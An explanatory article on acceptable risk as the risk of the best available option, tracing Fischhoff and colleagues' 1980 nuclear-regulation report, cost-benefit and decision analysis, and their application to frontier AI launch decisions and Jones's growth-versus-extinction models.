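# Acceptable risk as a choice among options

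## The question "how safe is safe enough" and the ways to answer it

In the regulation of dangerous technologies, acceptable risk is the danger to life or health that a society will put up with from a power station, a chemical, a dam or a medicine, since nobody can eliminate it entirely. Engineers and officials often ask "how safe is safe enough?", and by the 1970s many of them hoped to answer with a maximum chance of death or of a serious accident that every technology, or at least every reactor, would have to stay under.

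In *Approaches to Acceptable Risk*, a 1980 report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues argued that no single number defines how safe is safe enough. In their view, people choose between courses of action, and a risk is acceptable only as part of the best course available.

The dispute has returned with frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at any given time. A company about to train or release such a system has to judge whether the chance of a catastrophe is low enough to go ahead. The system might help someone make a biological weapon, for instance, or its operators might lose control of it. Governments have to decide when to stop the company. Neither has a long accident record from which to estimate the chance, and most of the people at risk have no say in the company's decision. Some proposals set a fixed numerical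 limit on risk, of the kind reactor engineers wanted, while some developers compare their own risk with the risk competitors would create anyway.

### How to read a risk number

In this field, a risk is the chance of a stated harm, together with its severity. "One in a million" therefore means little unless the harm, the people exposed, and the period are specified.

An annual risk of death of 10⁻⁶ means that a person has a one in a million chance of dying from that cause in the next twelve months. Over 70 years, the total chance is about 70 in a million, or one in 14,000. Agencies do not all use the same period. After a 1987 court ruling, the US Environmental Protection Agency decided that an added lifetime cancer risk of one in 10,000 for the most exposed person might be acceptable, according to the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. That is roughly 1.4 in a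 million per year. *Risk and Safety*, an article in the online economics library Econlib, puts a person's chance of dying from any cause at about one in a million for every hour of life, or nearly one in a hundred per year.

Powers of ten can mislead because steps that look equal remove very different amounts of risk. Going from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000 removes 90 percent of the risk, according to teaching material from the Open University, so the next step down removes only 9 percent of the original amount. Also according to this material, a one-in-a-million estimate is an upper bound, and the true risk is probably lower and could be zero. That is fair for the cautious estimates that agencies make for chemicals, but the estimated chance of a reactor accident can be too high or too low.

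Accident risk for reactors is usually stated per reactor-year, which is one reactor running for one year. Suppose a country has 100 reactors, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a serious accident per year. The chance of an accident somewhere in the country is then about one in 10,000 in any given year, and about one in 250 over 40 years.

The expected number of deaths is the probability of a harm multiplied by the number of people it would kill. If a million people each run an annual risk of one in a million, the expected number is one death a year, but the actual number varies. If the deaths occur independently, about 37 percent of years have no deaths, another 37 percent have exactly one, and the rest have two or more. An accident that has a one-in-a-million chance of happening each year and would kill a million people at once also gives one expected death a year, though almost every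 year would have none.

Whether a rare accident with many early deaths should count the same as many small accidents with the same total number of deaths is a question of values. In 1980 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of experts who advise the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, proposed giving the rare accident somewhat more weight. *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history that Hossein Nourbakhsh wrote for the agency in 2025, describes the proposal.

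Individual risk is the chance that one particular person will die or fall ill, and regulators often calculate it for the most exposed neighbour of a plant. Societal risk is the harm to the whole population, usually measured as expected deaths per year. One plant can have a lower individual risk than another but a higher societal risk. A remote plant that exposes 100 neighbours to an annual risk of death of one in 100,000 each causes 0.001 expected deaths a year. A plant beside a city that exposes a million people to a risk of one in a million each causes one expected death a year, a thousand times as many, although the risk to each neighbour is ten times lower. *Plan for Developing a Safety Goal* (Sege and Malsch, 1980), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's work programme on the subject, left open how far a goal should protect individuals regardless of how many there are, and how far it should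 consider the total harm.

### Why regulators wanted a number

*Acceptable risk* (Fischhoff, 1982) describes how agencies typically responded to a hazardous technology by setting minimum requirements for building and running a facility, without specifying the level of safety they hoped to achieve. Nuclear law had long worked in much the same way. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required "adequate protection" of the public but left the definition to the Atomic Energy Commission, which regulated reactors until 1974. The agency could not calculate accident probabilities. Its engineers made pessimistic assumptions about certain hypothetical accidents, required several layers of defence, and then judged whether a plant could run "without undue risk".

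By the 1970s other agencies were finding it hard to avoid numerical standards. The Food and Drug Administration had to apply a law that allowed certain cancer-causing drugs in livestock only if approved tests found no residue in the meat. The Cato Institute's *Stretching Delaney Till It Breaks* explains that no test can confirm that a substance is completely absent, so the law, read literally, would have allowed none of these drugs. The agency published documents in 1973, 1977 and 1979 on how sensitive a test had to be. Econlib traces the one-in-a-million standard to the agency's search for a figure essentially equivalent to zero.

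In 1980 the US Supreme Court struck down a workplace limit on benzene, an industrial chemical that causes leukaemia. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration had tried to cut exposure as far as technology allowed, without first showing that existing levels posed a significant risk. *If Cumulative Risk Assessment Is the Answer, What Is the Question?*, a paper on risk assessment in US agencies, describes the ruling as a strong signal that an agency had to quantify a risk before deciding whether to regulate it.

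Nuclear engineers had started earlier. In 1967 F. R. Farmer of the United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority suggested a criterion that linked the acceptable frequency of an accident to its consequences, measured by the radioactive iodine released. In 1973 the Atomic Energy Commission's staff suggested that serious accidents should happen less than once in a million reactor-years. In 1976 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards proposed the same figure to Congress as an interim criterion, but the committee defined a serious accident differently. The staff meant an accident that exceeded the radiation doses in the rules for siting reactors, while the committee meant one with consequences like those of a mid-sized airliner crash.

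Nobody could check a plant against such a figure until 1975, when the Reactor Safety Study offered the first method for calculating the accident risks of light-water reactors, the common commercial type. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* recounts that critics found unsound risk comparisons, incomplete data and flawed calculations, that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission partly rejected the study in 1979, and that its credibility later recovered.

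*Acceptable Risk* (Fischhoff, 1994) explains the appeal of a single acceptable level of risk. Designers and operators would have a clear target. An agency would settle the value questions once, when it set the standard, and its technical staff could then check compliance mechanically, without making political or ethical decisions in each case. The public could judge how well the agency was protecting it without having to learn how a reactor or a chemical plant works. A technology below the acceptable level could keep operating, and one above it would have to be made safer or shut down.

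In mid-1980 some of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's risk analysts were already suggesting a scheme of this kind. Sege and Malsch reproduced it. An analyst estimates the yearly probability of severe damage to a reactor's core and reads off how quickly the problem needs correcting:

| Estimated probability of severe core damage, per year | Action |
|---|---|
| More than 1 in 100 | Correct in days |
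| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | Correct in months |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | Correct in years |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | Consider correction |
| Less than 1 in 100,000 | No action |

Even this checking required some judgment. The analysts urged users to weigh the quality of the estimate, its possible bias and the potential scale of the consequences. The scheme also does not account for what a correction would cost or where the electricity would come from in the meantime.

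### The 1980 report and the 1981 book

In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Within two months, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards recommended that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) consider quantitative safety goals. The President's commission on the accident wanted the NRC to explain its aims better. The NRC replied that it was ready to issue an explicit policy on safety and on how much weight to give cost.

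Research for that policy was already under way. One project, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, was to develop methods for telling acceptable from unacceptable risk, and Oak Ridge passed the work to Decision Research, a firm in Oregon. The psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic wrote the report with Ralph Keeney of the consultancy Woodward-Clyde and Stephen Derby of Stanford University. They finished the manuscript in September 1980, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission published it that December. Cambridge University Press published it as a book, *Acceptable risk*, in 1981. The philosopher Ian Hacking called it "the best critical exposition of ways to think about risks" in a review quoted on the publisher's page for the 1984 paperback.

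The agency wanted numbers from these researchers too. Its plan gave Oak Ridge and Decision Research a second task, which was to draft specific limits for the probability of a core melt, for early and delayed deaths, and for damage in dollars by January 1981. That task is hard to reconcile with the main conclusion of the first report. Fischhoff and colleagues concluded that an acceptable-risk problem is a choice between alternatives, and that the choice depends on which alternatives, values and beliefs the decision maker considers. A society therefore has "no single all-purpose number" for acceptable risk, because nobody can say how much risk is acceptable without also saying what the options are and what each would lead to.

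### The five steps of a decision

An acceptable-risk problem is a choice among options, at least one of which threatens life or health. An option is any course of action open to the decision maker, including doing nothing or waiting, together with its costs, benefits and risks. Fischhoff and colleagues divided such a decision into five steps. A regulator might face one, for example, after learning that the backup cooling of an ageing reactor is weaker than its designers believed.

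1. *Objectives.* The regulator states what it wants: few deaths and illnesses, a reliable supply of electricity, bearable bills, perhaps fair treatment of the people who live next to the plant.
2. *Options.* It could let the reactor run, order a repair that takes months, close the plant and have the utility burn coal instead, or wait a year for a better study.
3. *Consequences.* It works out what each option might lead to. Running on might end in an accident. The repair exposes workers to radiation, and coal brings mining deaths and smoke.
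4. *Values and likelihoods.* It estimates how probable each consequence is and decides how much each one matters compared with the others.
5. *Choice.* It puts all this together and picks the best option.

Acceptable risk, in the sense the five authors defended, is the risk that comes with the option chosen at the last step, so it is a result of the decision. A tolerance number, by contrast, is a maximum probability of a stated harm that an authority fixes before anyone has looked at a particular choice.

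The authors named five reasons why each step is hard: people disagree about how to define the problem, crucial facts are hard to establish, the values at stake are contested or half-formed, people's responses to a hazard are unpredictable, and it is difficult to tell how far to trust the process that produced the answer. They thought the definition of the problem often determines the outcome. For example, a regulator who is deciding whether to close a reactor and leaves coal off the list of options will not count the people killed by coal smoke, so closing the reactor will look safer than it is.

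### Three families of method

Officials and researchers have proposed many ways of making such choices, and Fischhoff and colleagues sorted them into three families.

Under professional judgment, trained experts decide how safe is safe enough, using their own standards and experience. In the example, nuclear engineers would decide whether the weak cooling system is acceptable.

Bootstrapping uses the levels of risk that people tolerated in the past, or that occur in nature, as the standard for new risks. A regulator using this approach might ask whether a new reactor is more dangerous than the dams and coal plants that people already live with. The statistical technique of the same name is unrelated.

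Formal analysis calculates the best option from explicit probabilities and values. It includes cost-benefit analysis, which expresses consequences in money as far as possible, and decision analysis, which can also handle values that have no price.

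## Why options are accepted and risk levels are not

Everyday decisions show why people accept courses of action and not levels of risk. In 1994 Fischhoff gave the example of someone who decides to drive somewhere, knowing that it is dangerous. The same person might take a bigger risk to pass a slow car, or a smaller one by putting off the trip home until well after the bars close. The driver accepts a different level of risk in each case because of the option's other benefits and drawbacks.

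Options differ in cost, convenience and benefit as well as risk, so a sensible person does not automatically choose the least dangerous one. The best choice depends on the available options and on the decision maker's values and beliefs, all of which vary from one decision to the next. The risk of the best option therefore varies too, and a regulator has no reason to expect the risk level from one decision to suit another.

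Similarly, Cole and Withey (1981) wrote in *Perspectives on Risk Perceptions*, a review of psychological and political research, that societies rarely make public decisions about risk as such. People argue about a proposed activity, which has risks, benefits and less tangible features, and they may legitimately balance the risk against the rest.

### A worked example

Fischhoff and colleagues presented the argument in simple diagrams that plotted the cost of each option against its risk. In an invented example, 10,000 people live near the site of a planned chemical plant, and a regulator has to choose between two designs that would make the same product. Over the plant's 30-year life, design K costs $90 million and is expected to cause one death, while design L costs $20 million and is expected to cause eight.

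K costs $70 million more than L and avoids seven expected deaths, which is $10 million per death avoided. A regulator who would pay more than that to avoid a death should choose K, making the accepted risk for an average neighbour 1 in 10,000, while one who would pay less should choose L, making it 8 in 10,000. If the regulator would pay *v* million dollars to avoid one expected death, the better design is the one with the lower total of cost plus *v* times expected deaths. In millions of dollars, that total is 90 + *v* for K and 20 + 8*v* for L, and the two are equal when *v* is 10.

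Now an engineer proposes design M, which costs $15 million and causes 0.5 expected deaths. M is cheaper and safer than both K and L, so the regulator should choose it whatever *v* is. The accepted risk falls to 0.5 in 10,000, although nobody's attitude to risk has changed.

New options can also raise the accepted risk. Suppose that a new design, N, costs $5 million and causes two expected deaths, while M costs $15 million and causes 0.5. Choosing M over N avoids 1.5 expected deaths for an extra $10 million, or about $6.7 million per death avoided. A regulator who would pay at most $5 million to avoid a death should switch from M to N, which quadruples the neighbours' risk.

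Learning that an option is safer than expected can also increase the accepted risk. If K and L are again the only options, a regulator who would pay $15 million per death avoided prefers K. Then a new study finds that L would cause three deaths instead of eight. K now avoids only two deaths for its extra $70 million, or $35 million each, so the regulator should switch to L, which raises the accepted risk from one death to three.

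| Designs to choose from | Regulator would pay per death avoided | Best design | Accepted risk per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| K, L | $5 million | L | 8 in 10,000 |
| K, L | $15 million | K | 1 in 10,000 |
| K, L, M | $5 million or $15 million | M | 0.5 in 10,000 |
| K, L, M, N | $5 million | N | 2 in 10,000 |
| K, L, after the new study of L | $15 million | L | 3 in 10,000 |

Three of these rows show a regulator who would always pay $15 million per death avoided, yet the accepted risks are 1, 0.5 and 3 in 10,000. Someone who knew only those risks might think the regulator kept changing standards.

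This simplified example assumes that all the designs bring the same benefits, that every death counts equally, and that the regulator can put a price on avoiding a death. Real choices differ in more ways, so the accepted risk can vary for more reasons.

While deciding how to respond to a 1987 court ruling on its pollution standards, the US Environmental Protection Agency looked for a common level of acceptable risk. It surveyed a range of health risks and the standards that public and independent bodies applied to them. According to Fischhoff, the agency could not identify any fixed level as acceptable in all cases. It instead listed relevant considerations, including whether the harm is reversible, whether people take the risk voluntarily, the benefits of the activity, and the risks and benefits of any alternatives. The survey is weak evidence against a common level, since standards could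 also differ because agencies are inconsistent. But Fischhoff thought uniform standards would have been a worse sign, because agencies would then have been making the same demands of very different technologies.

People sometimes behave as though they had a threshold. They often take no precautions against a danger that seems unlikely enough, even if it could ruin them. This saves time and attention, but it does not show that they have judged the risk to be worth taking. A homeowner who never thinks about floods would probably still accept free flood insurance.

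### Four easy answers

Derby and Keeney (1981), in *Risk Analysis*, restated their argument in terms of alternatives, objectives, uncertainty and values, and criticised many of the "solutions" then in use. Four answers are especially tempting because they seem to let the regulator avoid comparing options.

A risk has nothing to recommend it by itself, but every option open to the regulator carries some risk, including refusing to allow the plant. Some people hold that no risk to life is acceptable, which would rule out every option. If the plant would make a disinfectant for drinking water, for example, refusing it could cause more deaths from infection than any of the designs would cause among the neighbours. A regulator can insist on no risk from one particular source, but people will then do something else, which has its own dangers.

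A regulator could at least follow the instruction "as safe as possible" by choosing the option with the fewest expected deaths, whatever it costs. Suppose K and L are the only designs, and an engineer offers to reduce K's expected deaths from 1 to 0.9 for another $800 million. The regulator would have to agree, at $8 billion per death avoided. If other safety measures could save lives at $10 million each, the same money would save 80 people. Most people who say "as safe as possible" mean "within reason", and they cannot say what is within reason without comparing costs and risks.

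Many regulators in the 1970s wanted a tolerance number, which is a fixed maximum level of risk. Suppose the law allows at most two expected deaths per plant. Design E causes 1.9 expected deaths and costs $200 million, while design F causes 2.1 and costs $20 million. Only E is within the limit, so society pays an extra $180 million to avoid 0.2 expected deaths, or $900 million per death avoided. Estimates of accident risk are also seldom precise enough to distinguish 1.9 from 2.1.

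The same limit can be too lax. A plant with 1.9 expected deaths complies even if the owner could cut that to 0.1 for $1 million, which is less than $600,000 per death avoided. An owner whose plant would cause 3.8 expected deaths could instead build two half-sized plants with 1.9 each, and both would comply although the total harm is the same. Fischhoff concluded that a single risk level for all technologies is logically defensible only if someone has decided on principle to ignore all other factors.

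A fixed price per life avoids the worst of these results. An authority that pays up to $6 million per death avoided would turn down E and the $800 million improvement to K, and it would insist on the $1 million improvement. But the authority still needs a full list of options. Suppose an old plant would cause 20 expected deaths if left running as it is, at no extra cost, and K and L are two ways of rebuilding it. Compared with leaving the plant alone, K avoids 19 deaths for $90 million, or about $4.7 million each, so the authority would approve K if it were the only rebuild considered. But L avoids 12 of those deaths for $20 million, so choosing K over L means paying another $70 million to avoid seven more deaths, or $10 million each. The authority would therefore reject K if L were also on the list.

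With a single price, every death also counts the same, even when the people at risk get none of the benefits. The price leaves out injuries, fear, and land made uninhabitable.

### How the definition of the problem settles much of the choice

The best option has to come from the list, so the people who write the list make a large part of the decision. An agency that regulates reactors can approve, modify or close a reactor, but it cannot tell people to insulate their houses, so it may never consider an insulation programme that would make the reactor unnecessary. If no company would profit from an option, perhaps nobody will work out its cost. Cole and Withey listed obstacles that can keep a society from its best choice, including a large investment in an inferior course of action, a lack of information about feasible alternatives, and pressure from motivated and resourceful minorities.

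Past investment changes which options remain. Suppose the regulator approved L before anyone had thought of M, and converting the finished plant to M would cost $100 million. The conversion would avoid 7.5 expected deaths, at about $13.3 million each. A regulator who would pay $10 million per death avoided would have chosen M at the design stage but should now leave L running. The accepted risk is 16 times as high as it would have been if someone had thought of M in time, even though the neighbours and their values are the same. A company that understands this has a motive to build the plant before discussing safety.

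Something similar happens when a whole society depends on a technology. Cole and Withey questioned what it means to ask people how much they would pay for cars or electricity when daily life is organised around both. Individuals may have few ways of changing their habits quickly, so the question has an element of coercion. A commuter who drives because there is no bus has preferred driving to staying at home, but might not accept the same danger if there were a bus.

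How people describe a hazard also affects which options they think of. An official who sees road deaths as a problem of careless drivers will think of training and fines. One who asks what happens to a body in a collision will think of seat belts and softer dashboards, and one who asks why people travel by road may think of trains.

Every decision also has a default, which is what happens if nobody acts or the evidence remains unclear. Suppose a factory uses an old solvent with four expected deaths. The best estimate for a new solvent is two, but the true figure could be anywhere from 0.5 to six. The factory has to keep the old solvent if the law bars a new substance until its maker proves it is at least as safe, but can switch if the law permits a new substance until somebody proves it is more dangerous. On the same evidence, a regulator comparing expected deaths would choose the new solvent.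 Legislators may have good reasons to put the burden of proof on new substances, for instance because early studies can miss harms that take decades to appear. But their choice of default settles many later cases before anyone has looked at a particular substance.

The risks of waiting depend on what happens in the meantime. A regulator who waits a year for a better study of a reactor's weak cooling system has chosen to let the reactor run with that system for a year, unless the operator shuts it down during the study.

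### Limits that come out of a choice

Regulators can still set limits on risk. The argument counts against deriving a limit from risk alone and applying it everywhere. An authority can compare the options for a whole class of similar plants, find the best one, and require the plants to meet its level of risk. Having a rule is itself an option, which the authority can compare with deciding case by case.

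Suppose there are 100 plants, a separate study of each would cost $3 million, and the authority would pay $10 million per death avoided. Under the limit of two expected deaths, a plant that has to choose between E and F ends up with E. This wastes $178 million, because E costs $180 million more than F and the 0.2 deaths it avoids are valued at $2 million. If only one plant faces this choice and the limit gives the right answer for all the others, the limit is a better policy than separate studies, because it saves the $300 million they would cost. If two plants face it, the limit is the worse policy, because it wastes $356 million.

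In *Setting Standards*, Fischhoff (1984) named three conditions that safety standards must meet to be effective. General standards have to be preferable to case-by-case decisions. Someone has to be able to justify a general safety philosophy that balances risk against other factors. Officials then have to translate that philosophy faithfully into working rules. Fischhoff wrote that agencies rarely develop and enforce standards this systematically, and that the standards often fail to achieve their aims.

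A limit derived from a choice also goes out of date. Suppose the authority set its limit at 1 in 10,000 because K was the best design at the time. Once M exists, a plant built to design K still complies, but it is twice as dangerous as M and costs six times as much. Fischhoff notes that the British Health and Safety Executive used "tolerable" for risks that people accept for the time being, until a more attractive trade-off turns up.

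Cole and Withey had other reasons to doubt that anyone could derive a socially acceptable threshold. Researchers did not know how people weigh risk against everything else, and politically active groups were likely to challenge any analysis that threatened their values. Better research might resolve some of that doubt, but the options argument would still apply if researchers knew everyone's values exactly, because the accepted risk in the worked example changed while the regulator's values stayed the same.

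The argument is also compatible with limits based on the rights of the people exposed to the risk. Someone can defend such a limit without believing that it gives the best balance of costs and deaths.

### When every option is bad

In a hypothetical case, a dam above a town of 10,000 people is about to fail. The expected death toll is 4,000 if everyone stays and 3,000 if everyone leaves by the only road, which is already flooding. Leaving is the best option, so a 30 percent chance of death is the acceptable risk in the sense that Fischhoff and colleagues defended, though hardly anyone in the town would call it acceptable.

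Fischhoff and colleagues left open whether even the best option is acceptable in an absolute sense, which they regarded as a separate and unsolved problem. Someone who says that leaving is better than staying has ranked two options, but the ranking does not show that leaving is good enough. In that respect, Fischhoff and colleagues replaced the regulators' question with a different one.

How much this matters depends on what an absolute verdict is used for. People who say that no version of a new technology is acceptable usually mean that society should do without it. Doing without it is also an option, so their verdict becomes a comparison. People in the town below the dam have no such option, and a verdict that both their choices are unacceptable would not change what they should do that night. It would matter afterwards, when the survivors ask who let the dam decay, who owes them compensation,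 and which other dams are in the same condition.

Part of the trouble is that the word "acceptable" suggests approval, and people who choose the least bad option may not approve of it. In 1994 Fischhoff suggested that it might be best to avoid the term "acceptable level of risk", because people so easily lose sight of the decision behind it. He wrote instead of acceptable technologies, which he defined as those whose benefits outweigh their risks for every member of society, a much stricter test than being the best option available.

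### Whether "best available" can excuse anything

A company could abuse the idea that the best available option is acceptable. Suppose it tells the regulator that its only options are to run its plant as it is, with eight expected deaths, or to close it at a cost of $500 million. Closing the plant would cost $62.5 million per death avoided. If that is more than the regulator would pay, the company can present the eight expected deaths as acceptable.

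Other people can challenge the company's list of options. Suppose a neighbour points out that a $15 million filter would cut the expected deaths to 0.5. The filter costs $2 million per death avoided, so running the plant unchanged is no longer the best option, and the company has to install the filter or explain why it would not work. A company that defends its risk as the best available therefore has to keep answering new proposals. If it only had to meet a fixed limit, it could stop looking for improvements once it complied.

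How well this protects the neighbours depends on whether they can make such a challenge. The company usually knows far more than they do about what filters cost and where the plant leaks. A regulator that can demand the company's studies may be able to narrow that gap.

The list of options also depends on who is deciding. One manufacturer might find that switching to a safer solvent would bankrupt it, because its product would become too expensive to sell while its rivals kept using the old one. A government could require every manufacturer to switch at once, which might cost each of them a little and bankrupt none. The old solvent can therefore be the manufacturer's best option even though the government has a much better one.

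## Cost-benefit and decision analysis

If the acceptable risk is the risk of the best option, someone has to work out which option is best. Formal analysis does this by calculation. Of its two main methods, cost-benefit analysis values outcomes at market prices where it can, while decision analysis uses the values of the person who has to decide. Decision analysis also often gets its probabilities from that person or from chosen experts.

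### A cost-benefit analysis, step by step

The figures in this example are invented. The ageing reactor whose backup cooling is weaker than its designers believed has ten years left to run. The regulator can let it run as it is, order a $60 million repair, or close it and have the utility burn coal instead.

Engineers estimate the chance of a serious accident at 1 in 1,000 per year without the repair and 1 in 10,000 with it. Closing the reactor removes that risk, but the replacement electricity costs an extra $40 million a year, including the monetary value assigned to deaths from coal smoke. The analyst estimates the cost of an accident at $20 billion, which includes the ruined plant, the evacuated homes, the lost electricity, and the deaths and illnesses.

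Multiplying probability by cost gives an expected loss of $20 million a year if the reactor runs unrepaired and $2 million if it runs repaired. The repair therefore reduces the expected loss by $18 million a year. Closing the reactor reduces it by $20 million a year but costs $40 million.

The repair bill falls due now and the savings arrive over ten years, so the analyst discounts them. A dollar today can earn interest, which makes it worth more than a dollar next year. At a discount rate *r*, an amount *B* due in *t* years has a present value of *B* / (1 + *r*)^*t*. The decision rule is to choose the option with the highest net present value:

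NPV = Σ (benefits in year *t* − costs in year *t*) / (1 + *r*)^*t*

At a discount rate of 3 percent, $18 million a year for ten years is worth about $154 million today. Compared with letting the reactor run, repairing it has a net benefit of $94 million, while closing it has a net loss of $171 million.

Sensitivity analysis means changing the inputs to see whether the answer changes. At a 7 percent discount rate, the repair's benefits still exceed its costs by $66 million. At 3 percent, the repair pays for itself as long as the annual chance of an accident without it is above about 1 in 2,200, so engineers who disagree about whether that chance is 1 in 500 or 1 in 2,000 would still get the same answer.

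The discount rate matters far more over long periods. Damage of $1 billion a century from now has a present value of $52 million at 3 percent and just over $1 million at 7 percent. An analyst using the higher rate would refuse to spend $2 million today to prevent that damage. Many economists discount future deaths too, arguing that money invested now could save more lives later. Critics reply that a death in 2126 is as bad as a death today, and that people today may not set that money aside for those alive in 2126.

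### How a life gets a price

The $20 billion includes a value for deaths, which have no market price. Economists infer this value from how much money people accept for taking small risks. They collect wages and death rates for many occupations and estimate how much more the dangerous jobs pay, after controlling for schooling, age and other things that affect pay.

Thaler and Rosen (1976) found that workers received about $200 a year for taking an extra 1-in-1,000 risk of death. If 1,000 workers each take that risk, employers pay them $200,000 in total, and one extra worker is expected to die. The value of a statistical life, meaning the total that a group pays or accepts per expected death, is then $200,000. Rappoport (1977) used a similar method and estimated $2 million. A regulator considering a safety measure that cost $1 million per death avoided would have rejected it using Thaler and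 Rosen's estimate but required it using Rappoport's.

Official values have since risen. The US Department of Transportation started with $2.5 million in 1993, according to its *Treatment of the Economic Value of a Statistical Life in Departmental Analyses* (2008). Its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which it updates on its website, now gives $14.2 million for analyses with a 2025 base year, up from $9.1 million for 2012. Consumer prices have only a little more than doubled since 1993, but the department also adjusts for growth in real incomes, because richer people pay more to avoid danger.

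The wage method assumes that workers know how dangerous their jobs are and could get safer ones. A miner in a town with a single employer may take the risk for very little extra pay. People who mind danger least also tend to take the most dangerous jobs, so their wages may understate what everyone else would want for the same risk. The price also applies only to small risks, since someone who accepts $200 for a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying would not accept $200,000 for certain death.

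### Where decision analysis differs

A decision analyst would ask the regulator how bad an accident is, instead of adding up prices. One technique gives each outcome a utility, a number for how much the decision maker prefers it. The best outcome (ten years without an accident or a repair bill) has a utility of 1, and the worst (an accident) has a utility of 0. The analyst then asks whether the regulator would prefer an outcome in between, such as paying for the repair and having no accident, or a gamble with a 99 percent chance of the best outcome and a 1 percent chance of the worst. The analyst adjusts the odds until the regulator is indifferent. If that happens when the chance of the best outcome is 99.9 percent, paying for the repair and having no accident has a utility of 0.999.

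The decision rule is to choose the option *a* with the highest expected utility:

EU(*a*) = Σ *p*(*s* | *a*) × *u*(*a*, *s*)

Here *s* stands for each thing that might happen, *p*(*s* | *a*) for its probability if the regulator chooses *a*, and *u*(*a*, *s*) for the utility of the result. Over ten years the unrepaired reactor has about a 1 percent chance of an accident, so letting it run has an expected utility of 0.99. The repair cuts the chance to about 0.1 percent and has an expected utility of 0.999 × 0.999, or about 0.998, so the regulator should order it.

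Both methods lead to the same choice here, but for different reasons. A regulator who would pay $60 million to remove a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident is treating the accident as a loss of $60 billion, three times the total from market prices. The difference might reflect fear, lost trust in the government, or a belief that one large disaster is worse than many small ones with the same death toll. Decision analysis can include all of these, but the answer then depends on whose judgments are used, and another regulator with the same evidence might choose differently. People may also have no settled view on questions they have never faced, so rewording a question can change the utilities they give.

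Cost-benefit analysis is less personal than decision analysis, but it also involves value judgments. Market prices depend partly on who has money, and the sum of everyone's gains and losses doesn't show who gains and who loses.

### Launch, wait or never

A small example shows how the list of options enters the calculation. Suppose an AI company has finished a new system. Launching it now brings a benefit of 100 if all goes well, but with probability *p* it causes a catastrophe that costs 10,000 and wipes out the benefit. Never launching gives zero. The expected value of launching is

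100 × (1 − *p*) − 10,000 × *p* = 100 − 10,100*p*

This is above zero as long as *p* is less than 0.99 percent. If these are the only two options, the company should launch at any risk below that.

A third option is for the company to wait a year and do safety work, which halves the risk and reduces the benefit to 90. The expected value of waiting is 90 × (1 − *p*/2) − 10,000 × *p*/2, or 90 − 5,045*p*. Launching now beats waiting only when *p* is below 0.20 percent.

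| Risk of launching now | Launch now | Wait | Never | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 89.9 | 85.0 | 0 | Launch now |
| 0.5 percent | 49.5 | 64.8 | 0 | Wait |
| 1.5 percent | −51.5 | 14.3 | 0 | Wait |
| 2 percent | −102 | −10.9 | 0 | Never |

Once the company considers waiting, the highest risk at which it should launch immediately falls from 0.99 to 0.20 percent, even though the system, the benefits and the cost of a catastrophe are unchanged. Anyone who had written a rule setting the tolerable risk at 0.99 percent would then have to revise it.

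How far the limit falls depends on how much the delay reduces the risk. If a year of safety work cut the risk by only a tenth, launching now would be the best option at any risk up to 0.98 percent, so the option of waiting would barely lower the limit. The company and its critics would do better to argue about how much a delay would reduce the risk than about how much risk is tolerable in general.

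Decision analysts can also calculate what more information is worth. Suppose the 0.5 percent risk in the table is an average, because the company thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the system is perfectly safe and a 10 percent chance that it has a flaw that makes the risk 5 percent. Without further study, waiting is best, with an expected value of about 65. If a quick test could reveal whether the flaw exists, the company would launch at once if there were no flaw, gaining 100, and never launch if there were one. The expected value would then be 90, so the test is worth up to 25, a quarter of the system's benefit.

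### Jones on growth and extinction

The Stanford economist Charles Jones has done two analyses of this kind for AI as a whole. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asked how long society should use an AI that makes the economy grow by 10 percent a year but carries a 1 percent chance of human extinction each year it is used. In the simplest version, all the growth and risk come at once, and if humanity survives, consumption stays at the higher level forever.

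Whether society should accept another year of AI depends on what a year of life is worth compared with a year's consumption. Jones puts a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and consumption per person at about $40,000, a ratio of roughly six. One more year of AI carries a 1 percent chance of losing something worth six times consumption, so the expected loss is 6 percent of consumption. The gain is 10 percent, so society should go ahead. But as people get richer, they value an extra dollar less and staying alive more, so the ratio rises. Society should stop when it reaches ten, because the expected loss then equals the gain.

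How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists often describe with a number γ. When γ is 1, utility is the logarithm of consumption, so each doubling adds the same amount of utility. When γ is higher, each doubling adds less than the one before.

| γ | Years of AI use | Consumption at the end, compared with today | Total extinction risk accepted |
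|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33 percent |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4 percent |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2 percent |

If the risk is 2 percent per year instead of 1, the first year's expected loss is 12 percent of consumption and the gain is 10 percent, so society should not use the AI at all, whatever γ is. When γ is 1, doubling the yearly risk therefore reduces the accepted risk from one in three to zero. A single fixed limit on acceptable risk would have to fall between those two values, and it would be wrong in both cases.

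When γ is 2 or more, utility has an upper limit, so even unlimited wealth cannot justify a large risk of extinction. With Jones's figures and γ at 2, today's consumption has a utility of 6 and infinite consumption has a utility of 7. Someone with those preferences should turn down infinite wealth if it came with an extinction risk above one in seven.

Longer lives are different, because Jones measures them in the same units as the lives at stake. Jones concludes that large extinction risks could be worth taking if AI also reduced mortality. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose people have a 1 percent chance of dying each year and discount the future at another 1 percent. A life that yields one unit of utility a year is then worth 1/0.02, or 50 units. Halving the death rate makes it worth 1/0.015, or about 67. A 75 percent chance of 67 is worth about 50, so the gamble breaks even at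 an extinction risk of 25 percent. This calculation counts only the loss to people who discount their own future, and adds nothing for later generations.

Jones's results also depend on whose γ is used. In *What point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, Jones points out that the entrepreneurs who design AI systems may tolerate more risk than the average person. Even if they agreed on every fact in the model, an entrepreneur with γ at 1 could favor stopping after 40 years and a member of the public with γ at 2 after four and a half.

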